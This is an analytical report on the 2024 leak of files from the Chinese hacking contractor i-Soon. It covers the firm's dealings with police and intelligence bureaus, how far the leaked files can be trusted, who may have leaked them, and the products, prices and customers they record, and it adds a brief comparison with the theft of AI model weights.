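# The 2024 i-Soon leak and China's market for contract hacking

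## China's security agencies, their hacking contractors and i-Soon

i-Soon, also known by its Chinese name Anxun, is a company that hacked foreign email accounts and networks and sold the results to China's police and intelligence services. In July 2022, prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, its employees broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly, part of the state's legislature, and copied data from it. They then tried to sell the emails to several branch offices of China's civilian intelligence service.

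Prosecutors say the theft came before the search for a customer. In espionage, an agency usually decides what it wants and then sends someone to get it. Stealing first makes sense only in a market, and China has one, in which dozens of regional police and intelligence offices choose among private hacking companies. Outsiders learned much of what they know about this market in February 2024, when someone posted more than 570 of i-Soon's internal files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. How the market handles stolen emails is also relevant to the newer question of what would happen to a stolen AI model.

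### The MPS, the MSS and the PLA

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is China's national police ministry. It investigates crime and is also responsible for political security, which in practice means protecting Communist Party rule. Its political security work extends abroad because exiled dissidents, foreign churches and critical newspapers keep their correspondence on foreign servers.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), founded in 1983, is China's civilian intelligence service. It hunts foreign spies inside China and runs non-military espionage overseas, work that the United States divides mainly between the FBI and the CIA.

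The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gathers military intelligence and prepares for cyber warfare. According to Malachiński's *The hidden network*, a study for the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, the PLA moved many of its hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force in 2015 and 2016. In April 2024 it reorganised again, creating an Information Support Force and a Cyberspace Force, whose duties seem likely to overlap.

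The army's hacking was once the most visible of the three. Security firms exposed one PLA unit after another in the early 2010s, and the MSS then took on a growing share of foreign cyber espionage. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Kozy (2022) attributed the shift partly to those exposures. He also cited the ministry's better links with private firms, less corruption and moonlighting among its staff, and its ability to recruit hackers without putting them through physical training or housing them in dormitories. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 to cut back on espionage, and intrusions subsided for a couple of years. i-Soon and its competitors then grew more active than ever, according to the Associated Press report *Inside Chinese hacking company's culture of influence, alcohol and sex* (Kang and Soo, 2024).

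Both ministries work through provincial and city bureaus, which make their own purchases. Malachiński, drawing on the researcher Alex Joske, notes that the MSS's provincial bureaus tend to have far more staff than the ministry in Beijing and specialise to some degree according to their region's foreign connections. These provincial bureaus have their own targets and reasons to spend money.

Help from the central government also varies by province. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, includes a leaked chat about software flaws that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. One person in the chat writes that the ministry passes these flaws to Jiangsu province every year, but not to every province. A bureau that gets none from the ministry presumably has to look elsewhere for its tools.

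The US Department of Justice says that i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus, and that these bureaus sometimes operate independently of one another. A company that one bureau turns down can therefore try another, and two bureaus could unknowingly pay for the same emails.

### Why a state would hire companies

Outside analysts most often say that the two ministries use contractors for deniability. An investigator who traces an intrusion to a company in Chengdu still has to show who paid for it, and US prosecutors allege that the ministries used contractors to obscure their involvement. Deniability failed in i-Soon's case, since the same prosecutors charged two MPS officers by name, one from Chengdu and one from Shenzhen. But such failures seem to do the state little harm. Malachiński writes that companies under foreign sanctions often carry on inside China and may even receive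 state money.

A second reason is skill. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, argued in The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China’s commercial hacking industry* that the MPS is less likely to have its own people who can carry out attacks. Most of the contracts in the leak were between i-Soon and branches of the police, which fits his argument. The company also taught MPS employees to hack for themselves, so some bureaus were buying training as well as the results of hacking.

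Hiring contractors can also save the agencies money. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), the second part of a four-part study of the leak by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, points out that customers of such firms no longer have to recruit specialists or spend heavily on developing products. When a contractor hacks at its own risk, a bureau that buys the stolen emails also avoids paying directly for failed attempts.

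The state gives up control when it uses contractors. Government and military units generally follow strict security rules, but Malachiński argues that auditing gets harder as contractors pass work to subcontractors. The first part of the German study, BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), goes further and describes an unregulated market in which individual actors can apparently do as they like. According to the BfV, Beijing first responded to the leak by making data about government contracts a state secret. That might hide future contracts, but it doesn't limit what the companies steal or whom they offer it to.

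Contractors differ from front companies, which have no real business of their own. People linked to the MSS or the PLA sometimes register these fake firms to rent servers or recruit staff. Malachiński gives the example of 13 fronts behind one hacking group. The fronts had similar names and shared addresses or registrants. i-Soon, by contrast, had salespeople, competitors and financial problems, and it needed customers to survive.

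### The company

Wu Haibo, who founded i-Soon in Shanghai in 2010, came out of the patriotic hacking scene of the 1990s. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China’s APT Menace* (2024) identifies him as an early member of the Green Army, China's first hacktivist group, which formed in 1997 and grew to about 3,000 members. Wu and others like him called themselves "red hackers" and offered their services to the Communist Party. The state at first condemned such groups, later tolerated them, and from about 2003 systematically recruited from them through competitions and job advertisements on hacker forums.

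Wu's career was typical of that generation. Many red hackers founded security companies or helped build the security teams of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to RUSI, a London defence institute. As a result, people who ran competing contractors had often known one another for years.

i-Soon's public face was that of an ordinary security firm, perhaps best known for its training courses. In its own presentation the company claimed that more than 3,000 students a year passed through its Anxun College, some of them from public security institutions. It was a certified supplier to an MPS bureau and held a secrecy qualification that let it take on classified work. In 2013 it set up a division for what it called "APT research". APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled and patient hacking team, usually with a state behind it. The division's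 actual task was overseas hacking projects, and it had three "penetration teams" to break into networks as well as a security research team.

HarfangLab lists three i-Soon subsidiaries. The Chengdu company, founded in 2015, handled research and development and the hacking. The Yunnan (2017) and Jiangsu (2020) companies mostly employed sales and technical support staff, as one would expect of a business with customers across the provinces. The BfV, relying on press reports, says i-Soon had 32 offices outside Shanghai. Given the size of the workforce, most of them must have been tiny.

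The size of i-Soon's staff is a little uncertain. HarfangLab puts it at roughly 70. OSSIR (2024), a French association of security professionals, found 72 employees in registration documents but about 100 at the time of the leak, and US prosecutors say the company had more than 100 at certain times. These figures could all be right for different dates. i-Soon's sales presentation is harder to reconcile with the low count, because it listed more than 70 people in the hacking teams alone. Either the company had closer to 100 employees by then or it was exaggerating the number for customers.

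### What the contractors trade in

Access is a working way into a victim's account or network, such as a valid password or a piece of malware still running on a server. i-Soon sold it separately from the data inside. HarfangLab describes three tiers of service: the company could hand over an entry point, copy the data and deliver it, or analyse the data and deliver a report. Access can expire, since a victim who changes a password may shut out everyone who bought it, but a thief keeps any emails already copied.

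Speculative hacking means breaking into a target before any customer has asked for it, in the hope of selling the result. The theft from the New York State Assembly appears to be an example. HarfangLab's analysts and the BfV conclude from the leaked files that i-Soon worked this way at least sometimes. The BfV also describes a variant in which hackers on a paid job take more than the contract calls for, presumably to sell the surplus to someone else.

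Resale means supplying the same stolen data or access to more than one buyer. In the Assembly case, prosecutors describe offers to several MSS offices but no completed sale, so the case is evidence of attempts to find a buyer, not of resale.

A data broker is a middleman who sells data or access that someone else stole. The British government uses the term more loosely, for companies that collect and sell personal data. i-Soon could also act as a broker. Prosecutors allege that a "close associate" of the company obtained access to mailboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry, and that i-Soon's chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, sold that access to the MSS.

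A threat group is a label that security researchers give to a set of intrusions they think one team carried out. Researchers usually see only traces, such as malware and server addresses, so the label may not match any real organisation. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* linked i-Soon to three groups that already had separate names, RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. Contractors also poach one another's staff and tools, as the analyst Mei Danowski told Krebs on Security, which makes it harder to tell one group's work from another's.

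### Model weights and custody

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are mostly the multipliers in that arithmetic. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions improve. Training the largest models takes months on many thousands of specialised chips.

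The end product is still only a set of files. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, about what a pocket-sized drive holds.

An exact copy of the model works as well as the original because it contains the same numbers, and the same program does the same arithmetic with them. The thief skips training, the expensive part, but still needs suitable software and many chips to run a large model. The owner's version keeps working, so the owner may not notice the theft. Once the file is on someone else's machine, the developer can't disable it or do anything equivalent to changing a stolen password.

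Custody of a stolen file covers who holds copies, who can access them and who could delete them. A holder is any person or organisation with a usable copy. People can have access to a file without holding it. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026), hackers linked to Integrity Technology Group, another Chinese contractor, ran a portal through which third parties could access stolen emails. Someone who only reads emails on such a portal depends on whoever runs it. If they download the emails, they become a holder, and deleting the portal's copy no longer gets rid of the emails.

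The trade in stolen mailboxes suggests what could happen to a stolen AI model. A thief who sells a file can keep a copy and sell it again, so any attempt to lock up a stolen model, or to bargain for its destruction, would depend on knowing where all the copies were. If i-Soon's staff had stolen a set of model weights, the first holder would have been a company of about a hundred people, many of them badly paid, and no government office might have known the file existed until a salesman offered it.

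The comparison has limits. No AI developer appears among the victims in the US indictment. A police bureau watching a dissident has an obvious use for a mailbox and can open it on any laptop, but it might have neither the chips to run a large AI model nor any reason to want one.

### Timeline, 2010 to 2026

- 2010: Wu Haibo founds i-Soon in Shanghai.
- 2013: The company sets up its overseas hacking division.
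- 2015 to 2020: It opens subsidiaries in Chengdu, Yunnan and Jiangsu.
- 2016 to 2023: i-Soon carries out the hacking that US prosecutors later charge, including the New York State Assembly theft of July 2022.
- September 2020: The US unseals charges against employees of Chengdu 404, a competitor that later sues i-Soon over a software contract.
- 16 February 2024: An anonymous user posts i-Soon's internal files on GitHub.
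- March 2025: US authorities announce charges against 12 Chinese nationals, as Tucker and Kang (2025) report in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*. Eight worked for i-Soon and two were MPS officers.
- August 2025: Britain and 12 other countries link three more Chinese companies to Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign whose targets included telecommunications networks.
- 9 December 2025: Britain imposes sanctions on i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group. In the UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025), officials accuse i-Soon of targeting more than 80 government and private computer systems.
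- 16 March 2026: The European Union adds both companies to its own sanctions list, along with two co-founders of i-Soon. China's foreign ministry urges Brussels to "correct its erroneous approach", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Sanctions Chinese and Iranian Companies for Cyberattacks* (2026).
- August 2026: The US disrupts the platforms of QTFY, a group that offers hacking services to the Chinese government and others, according to Kovacs (2026), in *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*.
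- October 2026: The FBI describes the portal for stolen emails that hackers linked to Integrity Technology Group ran.

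## The leaked files and how far they can be trusted

On 16 February 2024, an account called I-S00N began uploading i-Soon's internal files to GitHub. An analyst based in Taiwan found them and posted about them on social media two days later, which probably explains why Recorded Future dates the leak to 18 February. GitHub took the files down on 23 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, but others had already copied them.

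### What the files contain

The collection is small. Infosecurity Magazine counted 577 files, all text or images, totaling about 170 megabytes. *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* (Bajak and Kang, 2024), an Associated Press report, put the size at 190 megabytes.

Much of the text consists of thousands of messages from WeChat, China's main messaging app, some between employees and some with customers. In *Data From Chinese Security Services Company i-Soon Linked to Previous Chinese APT*, Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, counted 37 usernames in messages dated from November 2018 to January 2023. i-Soon's two founders, Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng, write as "Shutd0wn" and "lengmo".

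The business records include contract books, which name the partner and the end user for each deal and summarise what i-Soon had to deliver. The files also include product manuals, sales presentations, pay scales and staff lists. One list covers employees cleared for confidential work and has columns for Communist Party membership and for relatives or contacts overseas. The overseas column is blank for everyone, and the BfV suggests that foreign ties may have disqualified people from such work.

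The leaked staff lists don't show exactly how many people worked at i-Soon. Recorded Future takes a figure of 159 employees from the leak, while *Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen, 2024), an analysis for the security firm Margin Research, reports about 130 different names on the lists.

A ten-column spreadsheet of hacking operations gives details for each victim, such as the country, the type of data, the size and date of a sample, and the level of access i-Soon had obtained. The leak also includes samples of phone companies' call records, which show who rang whom, for how long and from where.

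Most of the stolen data is missing from the leak. In that same spreadsheet, i-Soon lists 820 gigabytes from a telecommunications company in Kazakhstan, which the BfV says was only the sample for prospective customers. The sample alone would be more than 4,000 times the size of the whole leak. Outsiders can therefore read i-Soon's descriptions of what it stole, but they can inspect only a few fragments and screenshots of the data. The leak also has no source code for the company's hacking tools, and the chats stop 13 months before the files appeared online.

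### Whether the files are genuine

Two i-Soon employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press and said that the company and the Chinese police were investigating it. One of them said the company told staff at a meeting on 21 February to carry on as normal. Bajak and Kang don't report that the two went through the files, so the employees confirmed the leak as a whole, not any particular document. A company representative refused an interview and promised an official statement later.

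The other main test was to compare technical details in the files with evidence from hacking campaigns. The chats and screenshots contain server addresses that researchers had already linked to Chinese campaigns. A forger could have copied many of these from published security reports, but other security companies told HarfangLab that some of the technical details matched campaigns nobody had discussed in public. A forger would have had great difficulty finding those details.

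Confidence in the files grew quickly. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, one of the first analyses, called their authenticity "still undecided". Zheng and Gao (2024) couldn't independently verify the files for their Bloomberg report, *A treasure trove of allegedly leaked documents on GitHub*. Unit 42 then judged them genuine with high confidence, and in March Recorded Future called them "almost certainly genuine". HarfangLab later wrote that specialists were no longer debating their authenticity.

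### The Chinese government's response

On 22 February a reporter from Agence France-Presse asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, to confirm or deny that the government hired contractors to hack abroad. She did neither, saying that she had no specific information and that China opposes all forms of cyberattack, according to the ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 22, 2024* (2024).

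HarfangLab, citing the newspaper Le Monde, reports a firmer denial from a government spokesperson, who said the state had "no links" to the activities. That seems inconsistent with i-Soon's own website, which until the leak had a client page listing the MPS first, then 11 provincial-level security bureaus and some 40 municipal police departments, according to Bajak and Kang. The MPS didn't answer a faxed request for comment from Bloomberg. None of these responses included a claim that the files were forged, and the police inquiry into the leak suggests that the authorities believed the files were genuine.

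### Who leaked them

The leaker prepared in advance. The email address behind the GitHub account was registered on 15 January 2024 according to SentinelOne, or 23 January according to HarfangLab. HarfangLab also found a very similar address at the same provider, with an encryption key dating from 25 September 2023. It couldn't establish whether this second address was connected to the leak, but if both addresses belonged to the leaker, the preparations took almost five months.

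Most analysts who have offered an opinion suspect that a disgruntled current or former employee leaked the files. The chats are full of complaints about pay and long hours, and SentinelOne thought that whoever selected the files meant to embarrass i-Soon. David Robinson of the Australian security firm Internet 2.0 told Bloomberg that it was "a very curated leak" and looked like a reprisal. Will Thomas, a researcher at the technology company Equinix, checked the leak's contents against the motives of six possible culprits and judged a vengeful former employee the most likely, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

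Mei Danowski also suspected an insider. She told Krebs on Security that the files came out on the first working day after the Chinese New Year and that the leaker must have planned it. But the upload began on 16 February, and the official holiday ran until the 17th. The first working day was the 18th, when the analyst in Taiwan drew attention to the files. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne shared Danowski's suspicion and cited the email address registered a month earlier. That doesn't distinguish an insider from a competitor or an intelligence service, which would also have set up an anonymous account in advance.

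The insider theory also has a practical problem. The leak includes screenshots from mobile phones as well as chat logs, and HarfangLab reasons that the leaker either had administrator rights on the company's systems or hacked into them. An employee who copied only files they could already access would have been easy to identify. HarfangLab suggests that an insider would have had to hack the company's network and leave China before publishing, which is conceivable for a professional hacker.

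John Hultquist of Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, said the leaker could have been a rival intelligence service, a dissatisfied insider, or a rival contractor. One competitor, Chengdu 404, was suing i-Soon at the time. The lawsuit might have given Chengdu 404 a motive, but it doesn't show that the company was involved in the leak.

The case that a foreign intelligence service leaked the files also rests mostly on motive. HarfangLab's analyst thought a foreign hacking group was the most credible culprit but admitted having no facts to support this view. The French researcher Baptiste Robert told the Associated Press that American and allied cyber operators were among the suspects because they benefit from exposing Chinese hacking. A spokeswoman for US Cyber Command wouldn't comment.

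Who leaked the files remains unsettled. In June 2024, Kwiatkowski's presentation of HarfangLab's research, *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak*, still listed a competitor, an employee and a foreign hacking group as possible leakers, each with a question mark. No stronger evidence seems to have emerged since.

### Why genuine files can still mislead

The leaker could also have withheld some files. Cary pointed out that leaking material about attacks on NATO would be highly inflammatory, so a leaker inside China had reason to leave it out. A foreign intelligence service might have removed evidence of intrusions into its own government's networks.

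The files seem to have large gaps. HarfangLab's list of the victims and possible targets it found in the leak has only one entry for the United States, a foreign policy institute. Yet the alleged theft from the New York State Assembly falls within the period the chats cover. An organisation's absence from the files is therefore poor evidence that i-Soon did not target it.

Someone could also have altered individual documents. HarfangLab saw no sign of this but warned that subtle changes would be hard to detect. The chats are plain text, so anyone could change a name or a number without leaving a visible trace. A claim is more reliable when it appears in several kinds of record, such as a chat, a contract and an outside firm's server data, than when it depends on one line.

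Much of the material is advertising. Bernsen describes the leak as "not a perfectly reliable source" because it consists of one company's sales pitches and its staff's views of the industry. For example, i-Soon claims in its sales documents that one piece of malware gets past 95% of antivirus products, and HarfangLab thinks the company may have falsely claimed some of its victims.

Translation is another source of error. Many early readers didn't know Chinese and relied on machine translation, as HarfangLab's analysts did for much of their work. SentinelOne welcomed its speed but thought China specialists would still have to work out how the companies and agencies were related.

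Some of the mistakes are easy to spot. HarfangLab calls one i-Soon product the "Microsoft Secret Extraction Platform", while the BfV calls what is evidently the same product the "Microsoft Email Encryption Platform". The tool breaks into Outlook mailboxes, so "encryption" is misleading, although the BfV describes its function correctly. HarfangLab's list of victims also includes a "Diplomatic Oil Service" in Kyrgyzstan. This is probably the foreign ministry's mail server, because the Chinese words for oil and mail sound alike and someone typing by sound can easily choose the wrong character.

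Even a good translation can leave it unclear which agency the writers mean. In the chat about software flaws from the Tianfu Cup, the founders refer only to "the ministry". Risky Business' *The I-Soon data leak* notes that they appear to mean the MPS, although the Jiangsu branch of the MSS would make more sense given its history. Bernsen followed the conversation further and found that the founders learned the flaws had gone to the police in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, which makes the MPS more likely.

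### The influence product

Analysts who read i-Soon's product documents closely found support for only a much narrower version of one early claim about the company. In the first days after the leak, Bajak and Kang wrote that Chinese police appeared to use i-Soon's tools to flood foreign social media with pro-Beijing content. i-Soon did sell a product called the "Twitter Public Opinion Guidance and Control System", a name that suggests propaganda.

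According to HarfangLab, the product was mainly a tool for breaking into Twitter accounts and monitoring them. The customer chose the accounts, and the system helped steal their login details by phishing. It then copied their tweets and private messages so that analysts could build case files. It could also group the stolen accounts and make them like, repost or publish the same material.

This last feature was the only real influence tool, and it would have worked on a small scale at best. The documents don't mention any way to create or manage fake accounts, which a customer would need to flood a platform. The customer would have had to hack another real person for each additional account, and that person might well have noticed posts they hadn't written. The system also couldn't monitor Twitter as a whole because, according to Kwiatkowski, its keyword search covered only individual accounts.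 HarfangLab suspects that i-Soon added the influence feature to satisfy an important client or to meet the specification of a public tender.

HarfangLab based these conclusions on the documentation, since the leak contains no code to test, and they concern only the influence feature. A tool that steals a critic's private messages endangers that person and their contacts even if it can't sway public opinion.

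Closer reading of the files sometimes strengthened a claim. The Associated Press initially found no sign that i-Soon had successfully hacked any NATO country. Six months later, the BfV described screenshots of folders that appeared to come from a French organisation, from North Macedonia and possibly from the Czech foreign ministry. All three countries belong to NATO. The BfV had no further information about the intrusions, so the screenshots suggest successful hacks but do not prove them.

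### How the main readings differ

The five main analyses of the leak drew on different parts of it and varied in how much they could check against other information.

| Analysis | Date | What it examined | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | February 2024 | A first pass through sales documents, chats and target lists | An initial comparison with earlier research on hacking groups |
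| Bernsen, for Margin Research | February 2024 | Founders' chats, contracts and sales pitches, for the structure of the market | Investment records, court charges and notices of hacking competitions |
| HarfangLab | March 2024 | Mainly product documents, with chats and victim lists | Other security firms' findings |
| Recorded Future | March 2024 | Servers, malware, staff identities and victims | Its own records of earlier intrusions |
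| BfV | August 2024 | The company presentation, target list, product lists and contract books | Press reports and published research |

Recorded Future was best placed to judge whether a particular intrusion had happened, because it had watched some of the victims' networks at the time. It separated near-certain targets from organisations that the files only mention, and put British, American and NATO bodies in the second, more doubtful group. SentinelOne had earlier included NATO among the organisations i-Soon appeared to have compromised.

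Analysts have interpreted the files' evidence about Britain's foreign ministry differently. Zheng and Gao reported that the files appeared to reveal a successful attack on the ministry. The BfV treats a screenshot naming British institutions as a list of possible targets, and HarfangLab includes a note that another contractor had already taken the ministry. If that note is right, someone may well have hacked the ministry, but not necessarily i-Soon.

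Agreement between the analysts is also limited as evidence when they rely on the same leaked chats. For example, HarfangLab and the BfV read the messages about speculative hacking the same way. This makes a simple mistranslation less likely, but it doesn't independently confirm that the hacking took place.

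## Contracts and price lists: what i-Soon sold, to whom and for how much

Most of the prices in the leak come from i-Soon's business records, some of which are better evidence than others. A product list gives asking prices for software, which show only what i-Soon hoped to get. A list of targets has sums of money next to some of the victims' names. The contract books list each deal and its price, and an entry there is fairly good evidence that someone agreed to buy. Complete agreements are rare in the leak, as Defense One's *China is turning to private firms for offensive cyber operations* (2024) points out, so outsiders can seldom check an entry against the contract itself.

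### Access, data and analysis

What a customer ended up holding depended on whether it bought access, data or a finished analysis.

Access could be cheap. A local government in southwest China paid less than $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police, according to a New York Times report in the Star Tribune. While the access lasted, the buyer could look up current records whenever it needed them, but it had to do its own searching and copying. After the sale, i-Soon could presumably keep using the same access or offer it to someone else.

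Police in Haikou, the capital of Hainan province, and a branch of the PLA in Hubei bought data instead. Their contracts, which Bernsen examined, required i-Soon to regularly collect and deliver the contents of victims' mailboxes. Customers asked for Gmail accounts, among others. i-Soon logged in to the accounts itself, so the Haikou police could read the emails without doing so, but only after the company had obtained them.

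The data also included bulk collections unrelated to particular suspects. The files mention a 459-gigabyte database of Taiwan's road network, and one document appears to contain a Vietnamese airline's flight records, with travellers' identity numbers, occupations and destinations. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch told the New York Times that the road data would help an army plan how to move troops around the island. Such collections could interest several agencies, unlike a single dissident's mailbox.

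Customers could pay i-Soon to read stolen files for them. According to HarfangLab, the company wrote briefing notes and reports, picked out documents of interest and sent its own experts to customers' offices to take part in operations. HarfangLab concludes that i-Soon could act as a private intelligence service. A bureau that bought only a report would have left nearly all the stolen material with i-Soon.

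The BfV describes how i-Soon planned a commissioned job. The company chose a target and aims according to the customer's instructions. If the target was valuable and well defended, i-Soon gave the customer inside information about it, such as its security standards, and drew up a preliminary plan. It then put together a team and chose or built the tools. Once inside, the team took the data the customer had asked for and, if necessary, looked for anything else of use, which could leave i-Soon with surplus data to sell. Afterwards, i-Soon gave the customer technical support.

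### Tools, platforms and training

i-Soon also sold products to customers who wanted to do the hacking themselves. The product list that the BfV studied has 22 products, most of them under "Public Safety" and the rest under "Blockchain Security" and "Enterprise Security". Prices ran from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan, depending on a product's expected service life, the number ordered and whether the customer bought a bundle. Some products came with a one-year licence, so a bureau had to pay again to keep using them after that.

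i-Soon's catalogue covered most of what a small hacking unit would need. It included malware for controlling computers and phones remotely, equipment for hiding where an attack came from, and a laptop preloaded with hacking tools. One device looked like a power outlet and attacked nearby Wi-Fi networks. The "Integrated Combat Platform" helped a customer's managers run many operations at once by letting them assign tasks, approve the tools their staff used and score each person's work. A separate connection carried stolen data back to the customer's internal network.

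Much of what i-Soon sold was ordinary technology made easier to use. HarfangLab thinks the company built its automated hacking platform, possibly its main product, on free tools that security testers already used, and that the selling point was a graphical interface. The BfV notes that people without much technical skill could operate it. This would have suited police bureaus and military units that wanted to hack but had few trained staff.

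i-Soon also bought from other companies. A list of purchases by its Sichuan branch includes Sonar-X, a tool for searching social media records, which came from its competitor Chengdu 404, according to KELA's *I-Soon Leak* (2024), an analysis by a threat intelligence company. In a leaked chat between i-Soon's founder and a senior employee, one of the two says that a project in Wuxi calls for Linux malware and that the company doesn't have any of its own. A customer could therefore pay i-Soon for a tool that another contractor had written.

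Some platforms came with data. i-Soon sold the police a system called Falcon for investigating online gambling, and promised to supply personal information about gamblers and update it regularly. The sales document is vague about where this information came from, but employees discuss hacking gambling websites in their chats. HarfangLab infers that i-Soon sometimes stole the data for the platforms it sold. A police bureau using Falcon may not have commissioned any particular theft, or even known which websites the data came from.

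Training went with the products. Bernsen found training on the product list for everything i-Soon sold, and the company's college offered self-study material, remote teaching and personal lessons, according to the BfV. i-Soon also sold a practice network on which students could rehearse attacks, although its salespeople complained that the lack of updates made the company look bad. (The product that the BfV calls the "Integrated Training Platform" is something else, a database for large amounts of personal information.)

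One piece of Windows malware may have come with its full source code and training for its users. A customer with both could alter the program, give it to another bureau and keep using it without i-Soon's help.

### What things cost

The best-known price in the leak is for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne posted it online three days after the files appeared. His post, which Dark Reading's *iSoon's Secret APT Status Exposes China's Foreign Hacking Machinations* (2024) reproduces, lists 400,000 yuan for the economy ministry and 350,000 each for the internal affairs ministry and the General Statistics Office. He headed the list "Payouts by target?", with a question mark. SentinelOne then described the sums as fees i-Soon had earned, while The Record wrote that the job "appears to have paid out" $55,000. The sums are probably fees, but none of these reports identifies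 the buyer or the contract.

The table lists i-Soon's asking prices separately from the amounts customers seem to have paid. Figures marked "about" are converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, roughly the exchange rate when the files leaked.

| Item | Yuan | US dollars | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 22 products | 30,000 to 800,000 | about $4,200 to $111,000 | List price | BfV |
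| Tool for hacking and monitoring X (Twitter) accounts | about 720,000 | $100,000 | List price | Star Tribune |
| Monitoring an email address for one year | about 900,000 | $125,000 | List price | Defense One |
| Monitoring an email address for three years | about 2.2 million | $300,000 | List price | Defense One |
| Personal data behind social media accounts | about 2 million | $278,000 | Quote, with no known sale | Star Tribune |
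| Data from Vietnam's economy ministry | 400,000 | $55,000 | Apparent fee, contract not identified | Dark Reading |
| Data from Vietnam's internal affairs ministry | 350,000 | about $49,000 | Apparent fee, contract not identified | Dark Reading |
| Data from Vietnam's statistics office | 350,000 | about $49,000 | Apparent fee, contract not identified | Dark Reading |
| Access to a Vietnamese traffic police website | under about 108,000 | under $15,000 | Reported payment | Star Tribune |
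| "Data acquisition service" for a company in Shaanxi | about 164,000 | $22,800 | Entry in the contract table | Defense One |

No signed contract has been published for any of these sums. The closest evidence is the contract entry and the reported payment for the traffic police website.

The highest figures are all asking prices, and customers may never have paid some of them. i-Soon noted internally that the $100,000 X tool was "under maintenance", so a customer might have had to wait for it. The New York Times wrote that customers could get the personal data for $278,000. Dark Reading then wrote that the data was worth up to that much to the Chinese government, which would be true only if an agency had agreed to pay it.

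The $125,000 that Defense One describes as the price for monitoring individual email addresses seems oddly high. It is more than twice what i-Soon apparently earned for data from an entire Vietnamese ministry, and well above the $10,000 to $75,000 per mailbox that US prosecutors later alleged. Few provincial bureaus would have paid that much for one address. Perhaps the rate was for a licence to i-Soon's mailbox software, which a customer could have used against many addresses.

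Cary thought the low fees showed how crowded the market was. He told Dark Reading that there were so many contractors that $55,000 was enough to get one to take on such a job. He also thought the price reflected the victim's security. Uren and Cimpanu (2024), in *Risky Biz Briefing*, quote him as saying that i-Soon would have earned more than $60,000 if the Vietnamese government had been harder to hack.

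That may be right, but a fee isn't the same as the cost of a break-in. If i-Soon was already inside the ministry's network, for another customer or on its own initiative, the fee only had to cover copying more files. The company could also accept less from its first buyer if it hoped to sell the same data again. And i-Soon paid its staff badly, which kept its costs down however good the victim's defences were. Vietnamese officials can tell from the price that someone was willing to hack them for $55,000 or less, but not how long the hack took or how many other customers paid.

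According to Bernsen, Wu Haibo claimed revenue of 70 million yuan for 2021, as much as i-Soon would earn from 175 sales at the economy ministry's price. Either i-Soon also had contracts much larger than the small jobs, or Wu was exaggerating.

### The customers

KELA counted 120 contracts in the ledger, which also lists their end users. KELA dates the ledger and the chats to between September 2020 and 2022, whereas Defense One describes a five-page table of contracts going back to 2016. KELA and Defense One may have looked at different files, or at different parts of the same one.

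i-Soon sorted its customers into four groups: public security, state security, the military and private companies. Besides the police contracts that made up the majority, The Record reports a few with the MSS and one with a military branch in Yunnan. Neither The Record nor KELA gives a count for each group or adds up the value of its contracts. The number of deals is also a poor guide to the money, since one intelligence bureau could have spent more than several city police departments.

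The customers and contracts that analysts have described individually come from all over the country.

| Group | Customer and region | What the records show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | Chengdu police, Sichuan | First client in the contract table | Defense One |
| MPS | The ministry's Third Institute, Beijing | A "remote evidence inquiry system" for China Unicom's network | Defense One |
| MPS | Haikou police, Hainan | Regular deliveries of mailbox contents | Bernsen |
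| MPS | Bayingol police, Xinjiang | A draft agreement to hack Uyghurs' email accounts, airlines and phone companies | Defense One |
| MSS | Bureaus not named | A few contracts | The Record |
| PLA | A branch in Hubei | Regular deliveries of mailbox contents | Bernsen |
| PLA | A branch in Yunnan | One contract, contents not described | The Record |
| Company | Shaanxi Xianxiang, Shaanxi | "Data acquisition service" for $22,800 | Defense One |
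| Company | Fujian Zhongrui, Fujian | "Sharp eye data analysis services" | Defense One |

i-Soon's website made its reach look even wider. OSSIR lists 32 public security customers, which is exactly the number you get by adding the ministry to the police departments of mainland China's 31 provinces, regions and province-level cities. Bajak and Kang counted only 11 provincial-level bureaus on the client page, so the page may have changed over time. A complete set of provinces looks more like a claim to serve the whole country than a record of sales. i-Soon had good reason to make such a claim, because it had to win over police departments city by city, and a nervous official in a small city might have found a long list of clients reassuring.

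Recorded Future found that i-Soon's work for the police included hacking foreign governments and phone companies, targets that analysts might have assumed were for the MSS. The police and the MSS evidently wanted some of the same information, which gave i-Soon a reason to offer one what it had stolen for the other. The overlap doesn't prove that it made such a sale.

Provincial police offices could also be suppliers. In a chat that Bernsen translated, i-Soon's founders say that the larger provincial offices either hand out hacking tools or ask their city branches for lists of targets, hack those targets and pass the access back down. A city bureau could get access from its superiors or buy it from a company, and one that did both might have paid for access the province already had.

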